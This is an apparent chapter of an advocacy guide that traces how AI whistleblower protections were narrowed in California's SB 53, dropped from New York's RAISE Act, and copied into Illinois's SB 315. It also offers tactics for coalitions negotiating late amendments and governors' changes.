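Sponsors often settle a bill's wording in its last weeks, in private talks with opponents, colleagues and the governor's staff. Advocates who have spent months on letters and op-eds may learn the result only when the amended text appears. The California Senate, for example, passed SB 53 without a dissenting vote in May 2025, but the version that came back from the Assembly in September protected a much smaller group of workers than the one a committee had approved in July.

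### A small bill becomes a package

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 alongside Senator Scott Wiener. Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), a log of every official action on the bill, dates its introduction to 7 January 2025 and its first amendments to 27 February. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) gives February as the month of introduction and describes the bill as largely about whistleblowers, so the January text was probably a placeholder. The bill's other subject was CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster.

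*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the 8 April hearing, describes an early version of the bill, which covered companies that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing. These companies could not punish employees for reporting a "critical risk" or false statements about how the company managed such risks. A critical risk meant more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Workers could sue, and the company would have to justify its actions by clear and convincing evidence. The committee had received no opposition in time for the hearing. It passed the bill 13 to 0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list for bills that nobody disputes.

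In July, Wiener greatly expanded the bill. The governor's experts had published their report three weeks earlier, and a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws had just failed in the US Senate. Amendments on 8 July added safety protocols, transparency reports and a duty to report serious incidents to the attorney general. A week later, the Assembly's privacy committee added audits and a scale of fines.

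Encode AI (2025) announced the expansion in a press release that quotes four people from the three sponsoring organisations. None of them mentions whistleblowers, though the release does, as does one outside supporter, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman. This is understandable because the transparency rules were the news that day. But whistleblower protection had gone from half of the bill to one section among several, and sponsors with more provisions to protect have more reason to give up part of any one.

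The expansion also came a week after the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which handles whistleblower law, had approved the bill. According to Plural Policy's log, SB 53 never returned to the committee, so the committee never voted on the July or September versions of the whistleblower section.

### What the trade groups asked for

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet led the business coalition that wanted amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes their July letter at length. The table compares the letter's main requests with the text of 5 September, which became law.

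| July request | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Count only a single incident, not a series of connected acts | Granted |
| Leave out publicly available information, federal operations and harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Granted |
| Leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats | Partly granted; these count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
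| Do not let the attorney general decide which companies the law covers | Granted; another department only advises the legislature |
| Accept existing model cards instead of a new transparency report | Granted |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional | Partly granted; reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Refused |
| Judge models by their risk, not companies by their size | Refused |
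| Protect contractors as "covered persons", without calling them employees | Contractors lost their protection altogether |

A matching amendment does not prove that the coalition's request caused it, because others may have asked for the same thing. Still, the coalition got much of what it wanted on the definitions and very little on enforcement. The last row, on contractors, is the strangest, because legislators went further than the coalition's letter had asked.

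### Two rounds of cuts

On 20 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee put SB 53 on the suspense file, where California's fiscal committees hold costly bills before deciding on them together. It released the bill with amendments on 29 August, and the amended text appeared in print on 2 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis of that text, still describes protection for contractors, but the revenue threshold for companies had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The analysis no longer mentions audits, so legislators may have dropped them in this first round.

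The Assembly made the second round of amendments on the floor on 5 September. The July column below combines Wiener's 8 July text with the privacy committee's 16 July amendments.

| | March | July | September (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees | Employees and officers, plus contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
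| What they may report | A risk to more than 100 people or $1 billion; false statements about managing it | A risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion; any breach of the transparency rules | A specific and substantial danger resulting from such a risk; any breach of the transparency rules |
| Companies bound | $100 million of computing for one model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations |
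| Maximum fine | None | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Source | Senate Judiciary Committee | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |

The March entry may list too few of the people protected. Senate staff mentioned only employees, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers.

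For the hearing on 11 September, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Only one item, the removal of contractors, directly concerns the whistleblower section. The list omits a change that probably affected more people. The July text covered any employee, but it covered contractors and advisers only if they were "involved with" managing catastrophic risk. The September text applied a similar limit to employees and replaced "involved with", which the trade groups had called too broad, with "responsible for".

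The list mentions changes to the definition of catastrophic risk but doesn't explain how they affected workers. In July the whistleblower section borrowed that definition from the transparency rules, so an amendment elsewhere in the bill could change what workers could report. Suppose an engineer believes that a model will help a criminal gang shut down hospital networks and that more than fifty patients could die. She could have reported that danger under the July text, but under the September text the attack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Or suppose a model helps one person release a chemical weapon in five towns over a month, killing twelve people each time. The 60 deaths could have been added together under July's definition, which included a "scheme, or course of conduct", but September's requires more than fifty casualties, or a billion dollars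 in damage, from a single incident.

The three imaginary workers used earlier to test a bill's text (the contract tester, the engineer outside the safety team and the safety team member) all qualified in July. After 5 September, only the safety team member clearly did.

One change expanded protection instead. The 5 September text applied the ban on retaliation to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, and kept the $500 million threshold for heavier duties such as the anonymous reporting channel. A safety researcher at a startup that trains a very large model but has only $50 million in sales is now protected, but would not have been under the July text. Every version also kept the remedies in the March text, including the employer's heavy burden of proof and court orders that a company cannot suspend by appealing. The trade groups did not object to either in their letters, as quoted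 by staff.

Legislators who relied on the official summaries could easily have missed all this. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), another floor analysis, covered the 5 September text but still described the whistleblower section using "critical risk", the wording from March. The Senate had to approve the Assembly's changes. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), printed at 10.23 p.m. on 12 September, refers to covered employees "as defined" but does not mention that contractors had lost their protection. Senators agreed to the amendments by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September.

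### Who wanted the changes

The San Francisco Public Press, citing Politico, reports that Wiener wrote to several AI companies for suggestions after the experts' report came out. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet before the vote. A spokesman said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance", and the company later endorsed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

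Anthropic's influence is easier to trace. When the privacy committee added a $100 million revenue threshold in July, its staff noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. That amendment dealt with which companies the bill covered, so it isn't evidence of what Anthropic wanted for contractors.

No public record identifies who asked legislators to remove contractors or to limit which employees qualified. TechNet may have sought more in private than it did in the joint letter, or the request may have come from a company, the governor's office or another legislator. Soon after the bill passed, Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall details of the late amendments. When the newspaper asked who was involved, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Three of his senior aides did not respond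 to repeated e-mails. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that groups had sent to committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office, citing an exemption that allows it to withhold them but does not require it to.

When a clause changes, an advocate should ask the sponsor's staff the same day why it changed. The staff may refuse to say who objected, but they will often describe the objection, and that is enough to draft a reply.

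### The split among supporters

Several groups that had supported the early bill disliked the final one. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the Public Press that the narrower scope threatened transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy had wanted the protections to be "fairly broad and fairly standard". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* credits the law for its internal channel and notices to workers, but criticises its limits on who qualifies and what they may report.

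Gandhi defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting companies' trade secrets. Encode has the stronger argument if the alternative was no law at all. Without SB 53, a safety researcher in California who reported a danger that broke no law would have had no clear protection. The transparency rules also gave every employee new violations to report under the state's general whistleblower law. Contractors gained almost nothing but were no worse off than before. All of this is consistent with Rosenberg's view that the law would be "nowhere near good enough" if California passed no other.

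Encode's defence is weaker when the comparison is with SB 53 as it stood in July. Trade secrets were already fairly safe, because protected reports could not go to the press or the public, and the privacy committee had exempted them from public records requests. Gandhi is probably right that fewer eligible workers would mean fewer abusive claims, but the limit also excludes honest ones, and he gave no estimate of either. Even after the narrowing, the trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further.

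His case would be much stronger if the governor or a pivotal legislator had insisted on the cuts. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI bill a year earlier, so it was reasonable to fear another veto. But nobody has said publicly that the bill would have failed if it had covered contractors.

The choice can be put in numbers, all invented here. Suppose a group rates the July whistleblower section at 8 out of 10 and the September one at 4, and thinks the narrower bill has an 85% chance of becoming law. Accepting the cuts is worth 0.85 × 4 = 3.4. Refusing them is worth more only if the broader bill's chance of becoming law, p, satisfies

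p × 8 > 3.4, so p > 0.425.

A group should have fought the cuts if it gave the broader bill a 60% chance, but accepted them if it gave the bill 30%. Ewen and Gandhi could agree on every value in this calculation except p. The value of 4 is also debatable, because it should include the effect on other states. Connecticut and Illinois later adopted almost the same definition of a covered employee, so the narrow wording was a bigger loss than it looked in Sacramento.

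### A trade over fines

Staff described the cut in the maximum fine, from $10 million to $1 million, as a concession to opponents. The full scale of the cut is more complicated, because July's committee amendments had set different caps for different violations. The September text replaced these with a single cap, with the amount of the fine depending on severity.

| Violation by a large developer | July cap | September cap |
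|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no danger to life | $10,000, or nothing if it is a first violation and the company corrects it within 30 days | $1 million |
| Knowing without danger, or unknowing with danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum fine fell for the worst violations and rose for the mildest. A court would be unlikely to impose $1 million for a late report, but company lawyers still have to plan for it. In their September letter, the trade groups complained that a company could be fined $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" with no chance to correct it.

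None of these fines punishes retaliation, which the bill dealt with separately through workers' lawsuits. A group concerned mainly with whistleblowers could therefore have offered to restore July's treatment of minor violations in return for contractor coverage:

Advocates could offer to restore the $10,000 cap and the 30-day grace period for unknowing violations that endanger nobody, in return for replacing "covered employee" with "covered person" and including contractors who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

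The first sentence reduces the maximum fine by $990,000 for a company that accidentally misses a deadline, or to nothing if the company corrects the mistake in time. The second sentence uses the trade groups' term from July. Nobody knows whether the groups would have accepted the proposal, and they might have asked for the 60 days they originally wanted. But it would have tested whether their objection was really about contractors.

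The sponsoring organisations might have objected more than the trade groups. The AI safety groups cared a great deal about the transparency rules, which the fines enforce, and Economic Security California Action wanted to protect CalCompute. A whistleblower group cannot offer to trade away something its allies consider essential. A coalition supporting a package needs to agree on priorities across the whole bill, including sections some members care little about, before anyone starts to bargain.

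### Fallback wording for outside testers

When a sponsor says that a clause must be removed, the most useful reply is a weaker clause that the sponsor can insert the same day. SB 53's drafts and letters contain three versions, of differing strength, of a clause covering people who are not employees.

1. Contractors who work on catastrophic risk have the same rights as employees. This was the July definition.
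2. They have the same rights under a separate name, so that the bill does not affect their employment status elsewhere. This was the trade groups' suggestion.
3. They cannot sue over a lost contract, but no contract can stop them from warning the authorities. July's text contained a clause of this kind for outside organisations that helped a developer to assess catastrophic risk, and for those organisations' own staff.

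The third version is a good deal weaker than the others. The company could still drop a contract tester who wrote to the attorney general, but it could not use her confidentiality agreement to keep her from writing. It would also cover people whom the first two might miss, such as an evaluation firm's employees. Drafted for the September text, it might read:

> A frontier developer shall not make or enforce a contract that prevents a person or organisation hired to test its models from reporting to the Attorney General or a federal authority a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

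Companies would find it awkward to oppose this in public because they would have to defend contracts that keep safety testers from talking to the government.

A group can also accept a narrower clause in return for a stronger remedy. SB 53 does not mention equity, which OpenAI's exit agreement had threatened and which may be worth far more to a senior researcher than lost salary. An advocate who could not stop the bill from protecting only safety staff might have asked for damages that expressly include forfeited shares. This would have been a reasonable trade for a group whose clients are senior researchers, but a poor one for a group that represents contractors, who rarely have shares to lose.

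### The last two weeks

California's constitution requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before the final vote, which gives advocates some time to react to a late amendment. They had a week for SB 53, and events around that time suggest how advocates can time their responses.

The suspense file was the first point at which legislators could cut the bill without publicly debating each change, so each group should have told the sponsor in writing before 29 August which terms it considered essential. The supporters' letter that committee staff quoted in July did not mention contractors, although the bill covered them at the time.

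From 2 to 5 September, someone has to compare each new text with the previous one, starting with the definitions. Testing a whistleblower section against the three imaginary workers takes about an hour and would have revealed every important change described here. Official summaries are not a substitute because they can be out of date, as the floor analyses were.

On 8 September, the Assembly sent SB 53 back to the privacy committee under a rule for bills that have changed substantially on the floor. Supporters could have asked for the Judiciary Committee to hear it too, since the privacy committee's staff had written that the merits of the whistleblower section fell under Judiciary's jurisdiction. Leaders might have refused for lack of time, but the request would have drawn attention to the change.

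According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses at the 11 September hearing, with two minutes each. Everyone else could give only a name, an organisation and a position. Four minutes per side was not enough to explain a rewritten bill, so a group with a specific objection needed to have sent it to every member beforehand. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1, and the full Assembly passed it the next day.

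### When to withdraw support

Neither The Signals Network nor Oakland Privacy appears to have changed its position before the vote. The Senate's 9 September analysis, dated four days after the amendments, still lists both as supporters. Their criticism appeared in the press only after the governor signed the bill. They may have had too little time, or decided that a narrow law was better than none.

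One supporter's withdrawal would probably not have stopped SB 53, which had about fifty other supporters and passed the Assembly 59 to 7. Withdrawal by one of the three sponsoring organisations could have had more effect, because losing a sponsor in the last week would have been news and might have worried the governor. A threat to withdraw works best in private and before the text is final. A group that makes the threat and then stays will find it harder to use again.

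An ordinary supporter that objects to an amendment can write that it still supports the bill but asks legislators to restore the July definition. This puts the objection on record for the next session and for other states that may copy the text. Withdrawing support entirely makes sense if the amended bill would leave the group's own people worse off than existing law does, or if the sponsor keeps using the group's name to advertise protections that are no longer in the bill.

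Groups often accept a weak clause because they expect to improve it later, but that expectation needs some support in the text. Wiener told the Public Press in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53. The law does require the Department of Technology to recommend every year, from 2027, whether legislators should change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "covered employee". Adding that term to the list in September 2025 would have placed almost no burden on the companies, and would have given contractors' advocates an official occasion each year to ask for contractors to be restored to the definition.

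## Getting the governor's signature

A bill that has passed both chambers still goes to the governor, who can often win changes that opponents failed to get in committee. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier AI bill and signed its successor exactly a year later. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed her state's bill only after the sponsors agreed to replace most of the text. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed his state's bill quickly.

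### What a governor can do

A governor can usually let a bill become law without a signature by taking no action before the deadline. This suits a governor who doesn't want credit for the bill or a fight over it. Campaigns rarely ask for this, but they should if a signature looks unlikely, because an unsigned law protects workers just as well as a signed one.

Legislators can override a veto with a large enough majority, but few campaigns should count on that. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

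States differ most in how a governor gets changes.

| State | Time to decide | If the governor does nothing | How the governor gets changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 12 days, or about a month for bills from the end of the session | Bill becomes law | Private talks before the final vote |
| New York | 10 days from delivery, not counting Sundays | Bill becomes law if the legislature is still in session | Chapter amendment, agreed after the final vote |
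| Illinois | 60 days from delivery | Bill becomes law | Private talks, or a veto that sends the bill back with new wording |

New York's ten days can start months after a bill passes, because legislators traditionally hold it until the governor asks for it, as MultiState explained in June 2025. For example, they passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and Hochul waited until 22 December to request it and veto it. She can also offer to sign a bill if legislators promise to change it afterwards through a chapter amendment. They aren't legally required to keep that promise, but no legislature has broken one. Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way, more than any of her predecessors.

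A campaign has to prepare for the governor before the sponsor files the bill. It needs to know what the governor has vetoed and why, and which aides handle technology and labour, since either group could end up reviewing a whistleblower clause. Those aides are worth briefing while the bill is in committee, when one amendment can fix a problem. The coalition's written list of essential terms should also cover deals made after the final vote, because a New York sponsor may have only days to respond to a completely new text.

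### California's second attempt

SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's first frontier AI bill, drew major lobbying campaigns from the tech industry and enough press attention to inspire a short documentary, according to MultiState. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe, including the ability to shut a model down, which critics called a "kill switch". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. National Law Review attributes the veto to worries that the bill was too broad and could stifle innovation. In his veto message, Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

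The same month, he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to develop "workable guardrails". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener later rebuilt SB 53 around the group's report.

This was shrewd, because a governor cannot easily dismiss the advice of experts he chose. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described it as enacting the group's recommendations, but acknowledged that the group's report endorsed no specific legislation. The release quoted one supporter, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, crediting "Senator Wiener and Governor Newsom's working group". A campaign loses nothing by sharing credit with the governor, and doing so helps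 him explain why he signed the second bill after vetoing the first.

The argument for regulation also changed. Supporters of SB 1047 had wanted the state to make developers behave safely, while supporters of SB 53 mostly argued that the public should be able to see what developers were doing. Wiener's office pointed out that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test their models and write safety protocols, and presented the bill as holding every large developer to those promises. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for a company's safety plan. Companies only had to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. Wiener's office also stressed that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

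SB 53 did not address Newsom's main objection to the vetoed bill. Like that bill, it applies only to models above a computing threshold, and legislators refused when trade groups asked them to judge models by risk instead of size. But SB 53 demands less of large developers, whose burden had been the industry's complaint. An advocate planning a second attempt after a veto should read the opponents' letters as closely as the veto message.

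SB 53 dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and general duty to prevent catastrophe, and legislators later removed audits from the new bill. The final SB 53 also protects only covered employees as whistleblowers, whereas SB 1047 had protected corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Newsom did not object to SB 1047's whistleblower section in his veto message, so the veto does not explain the narrower coverage.

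Nobody can say which change won Newsom's signature. By September 2025 he had his experts' report, a milder bill, an endorsement from Anthropic and evidence that Congress was not about to act, and his office had helped shape the final amendments. A campaign with an expert group but the same duties as SB 1047 might well have ended in a second veto.

### How New York's whistleblower section disappeared

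The RAISE Act lost its whistleblower section months before Hochul negotiated over the bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025 with a memo that listed four duties for AI labs, including not firing employees who flag risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the whistleblower section covered contractors as well as employees.

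Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described the section on 12 May. The section barred large developers from retaliating against workers who told their employer or the attorney general about a "substantial risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employers could not stop workers from making such reports and had to post notices of workers' rights. A worker could ask a court for a temporary order, and penalties could reach $10,000 per employee for each violation.

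The bill that legislators passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains none of these protections. Section 1422, which used to contain them, now deals with fines. The Assembly's version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was amended twice, according to its heading, first in the Committee on Science and Technology and then in the Committee on Codes. Whistleblower Network News reported that the bill was still in the first committee on 12 May. Legislators therefore probably removed the protections between that date and 12 June, when the Senate passed the bill (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). They may have done so earlier if the May article relied on an older version of the bill.

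Bores told MultiState that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the section he dropped. He was largely right, because section 740 of that law was broader than the dropped section. None of the published accounts mentions a company asking for the removal.

Workers still lost a ban on employers preventing reports, which section 740 lacks, and apparently the right to go straight to the attorney general, since section 740 usually makes them tell the employer first. A better amendment would have removed the duplicated protections and kept those two rules, perhaps with an anonymous internal channel like California's. Advocates who hear that "existing law already covers this" should ask for a clause-by-clause comparison, because the claim is often true of most of a section but not all of it.

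### Ten days in December

Hochul sent her changes to the sponsors on Tuesday, 9 December 2025, 180 days after the Senate vote. That started the ten-day clock, which ran out on 20 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that her office had crossed out the original text and replaced it with wording almost identical to SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* (2025) cites one person who had seen the changes and said the message was "Take it or leave it". Another saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill. MultiState also reports that Hochul threatened a veto if the sponsors refused.

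The people quoted were anonymous and clearly preferred the original bill. The texts bear out most of what they described, however.

| | Passed in June | Hochul's reported proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | As proposed |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk | Developers may not release them | No ban | No ban |
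| Smaller models trained on a large model's output | Covered above $5 million in computing | Not covered | Not covered |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Only after harm | Within 72 hours, mostly after harm |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California, and the higher fine for repeat violations. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million fine, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, added provisions that California does not have. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, can write detailed rules. Large developers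 must file a statement with the office every two years naming their major owners, and they must pay its running costs.

The final law also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from a hundred or more deaths or serious injuries to more than fifty, although they must come from a single incident.

The changes also have a less visible effect on whistleblowers, because they alter what counts as a violation. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the company tells nobody. Under the June text, the company would have broken the law if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, and an employee could have reported that violation. Under the final text, the company must report a theft only if it causes death or injury. Section 740 still protects an employee who reports a danger, but the employee now has to show that the danger is substantial and specific instead of pointing to a missed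 deadline.

She does have somewhere new to send the report, because the new office must set up a way for the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents. But the office "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Advocates could ask it to address this difference in its rules.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are in California's Labor Code, separate from its transparency rules, and the New York text borrows only the transparency rules. December was a chance to ask for California's anonymous internal channel, but nobody seems to have done so. The sponsors had ten days, were trying to save fines and deadlines, and had already said that New York's Labor Law was enough. Copying the whole California section, with its narrow definition of a covered employee, might have weakened section 740 of that law, although the final text does include a savings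 clause.

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December, with the promise of a chapter amendment to replace it. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The June text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, on 19 March, so the stronger law was apparently in force on paper for about a week. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 the new office must recommend any updates to the law every year. The law doesn't restrict the subject of these recommendations, so advocates can ask the office to recommend an internal channel and a ban on silencing contracts.

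### Who pressed Hochul

The San Francisco Public Press describes the 455-line New York amendment as a wholesale rewrite and sees it as proof that wealthy industries can get governors to enact their preferred wording. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published by the AI policy news site Transformer, traced at least $300,000 spent on lobbying and advertising in 2025 by the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. More than $250,000 of that was in lobbying contracts listed in state disclosure records, and the rest was traced through advertising data. The group's ads gave readers a form letter to send to the governor.

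The network paid Google almost $60,000 to show ads against the RAISE Act more than 6 million times, or about one cent per showing. A small coalition could afford to run ads in response at that price, though nobody has measured whether such ads changed Hochul's mind.

A second group, the political committee Leading the Future, attacked Bores himself, who was running for Congress. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios reported that AI companies had urged New York to follow SB 53 more closely, but neither Axios nor Lapowsky names OpenAI among them. Brockman's contribution is not a company position, although a governor may not care much about the difference.

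One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." This is doubtful as a full explanation because Leading the Future's ad appeared in the same week as Hochul's rewrite, which her staff must have started earlier, though she may have known what the committee was planning. On the other side, Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said that donations have no effect on her decisions.

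Another explanation, that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's, seems to fit the details better. People close to the talks told Lapowsky that Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's, so Hochul went further than the local industry had asked. President Trump had just promised an executive order against differing state rules, and a shared text was easier to defend. Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC told Fox News that matching California would help create a de facto national standard. In the same article, Bores blamed "AI oligarchs". Both may be right, since a company that wants weaker rules can benefit from a demand for uniformity.

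Charities cannot respond with similar spending, because federal law bars 501(c)(3) organisations from taking part in candidates' campaigns. They can search lobbying disclosures, as Transformer did, and tell reporters who is lobbying. They can also offer the governor public support from people she trusts. A poll showing 84% support for RAISE, and endorsements from unions and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, did not prevent the rewrite, but they may have helped to rule out a veto, which insiders already thought unlikely in October.

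The sponsors treated the outcome as a victory. Their statement on the day of signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), called the law "nation-leading" and said they had won despite millions in lobbying by large technology companies. This was politically sensible, since Hochul still had to sign the amendment and the sponsors may need her again. A whistleblower group had less reason to celebrate, and could have thanked the sponsors while saying plainly what the law left out.

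### Illinois passes an audit requirement

Illinois legislators began with bills that two governors had already signed. SB 315, by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, combined California's framework and whistleblower sections with New York's 72-hour deadline, fines and filing fees. Its main addition was an annual audit by an independent firm, which no other state requires.

Supporters included the Secure AI Project, whose policy director, Scott Wisor, helped shape the bill, and the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for disclosure by AI companies. Anthropic said it was the first AI lab to support the bill, in a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also endorsed SB 315 and called the approach a kind of "reverse federalism", according to Engine. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that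 the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set "a de facto national direction of travel".

Trade associations focused on the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet said on 20 May that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification, Dougherty reported. At a House committee hearing, one opponent said the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues” this session*. Representative Bob Morgan, a Democrat, questioned why anyone would oppose independent checks.

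The opponents had a point about 2026, but the bill gives the market time to develop. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the signing. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The complaint about subjective judgements is weaker, because the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own published framework. Wisor saw that as the bill's limit, since a company could do everything its framework promised, pass the audit, and still release something dangerous.

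Other critics thought the bill was too secretive because it exempts some safety reports and audit materials from public records requests. Supporters answered that the exemptions protect cybersecurity and trade secrets. Companies must still publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit. A broad exemption can hide a company's failures from the public, but without an exemption for employees' reports, a company could request a report and work out who wrote it. Whistleblower groups should therefore defend the exemption for employees' reports, even if they oppose the broader one.

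The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, with only Republicans opposed, and the House passed it unanimously. Both votes far exceeded the three-fifths needed to override a veto in Illinois, so Pritzker would have gained little by vetoing it. He also had political reasons to sign, and he used the ceremony to accuse Congress and the president of failing to act.

Press accounts of the hearings record no objection to the whistleblower section. Its supporters could probably have asked for more, since the two best-known labs already backed the bill and the trade associations were focused on audits. One sentence linking SB 315's ban on retaliation to the remedies in the state's general Whistleblower Act would have closed the bill's biggest enforcement gap, and either lab would have found it hard to withdraw its endorsement over that addition.

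### Why the companies agreed

Companies may accept a rule because it requires little of them, or because another state already makes them follow it. The reason matters to advocates in the next state, because companies will resist widening a rule they accepted for being narrow, while accepting a rule they already follow elsewhere adds almost no burden.

California is the simplest case because no other state had a frontier AI law when Newsom signed SB 53. Part of the work it required was not new, since the European Union already required developers to give regulators their safety plans, though not to publish them. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it turned practices the company already followed into law, but most organised business groups opposed it or asked for further changes. The limited acceptance it did get came from its narrow text and its reliance on practices developers already followed.

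Illinois came third among the three, which makes it possible to compare its clauses.

| Clause in SB 315 | Did another state already require it? | How narrow is it? | Likeliest reason for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes, California and New York | The company sets its own standards | Both |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, New York, from the same date | Mostly after someone is hurt | Existing duty |
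| Protection for covered employees, with an anonymous channel | Yes, California and Connecticut | Covers a small group of staff | Both |
| Annual independent audit | No | Checks the company against its own framework, from 2028 | Narrow text |

The audit is the best test in the table of whether the labs supported the bill because of their existing duties, since the audit was new. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill with the audit in it, so existing duties cannot be the whole reason. However, a company can endorse a bill without liking every clause, and either lab may have disliked the audit but accepted it to get a shared national text. Engine, which represents startups, suspects that such a template suits the largest developers best.

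For the whistleblower section, the two explanations cannot be separated, because Illinois legislators copied a definition that was both narrow and already law in California, where the major labs have most of their staff. The companies' silence on it therefore does not show how they would react to a broader one. In New York, employers have been subject to the broader section 740 since 2022, and companies that wanted the state to match California on AI safety are not reported to have asked it to narrow section 740. That suggests they can tolerate broad protection, at least when it applies to every employer.

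OpenAI's reversal between 2024 and 2026 is ambiguous in the same way, because SB 1047 was broader than SB 315 and would also have been the first law of its kind. Niedermeyer's testimony emphasized "aligned frameworks", which suggests that uniformity was the main attraction. But OpenAI supported the Illinois bill even though its audits broke that uniformity, so the labs will apparently accept a modest addition.

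If that is right, advocates in a fourth state should decide early which addition to ask for. They could copy SB 315 almost word for word but replace "covered employee" with "covered person," a term that California's business groups suggested and that includes contractors. The large developers would have little else to object to, and the governor would receive a bill that mostly repeats three existing laws.

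## Defending a state law after it passes

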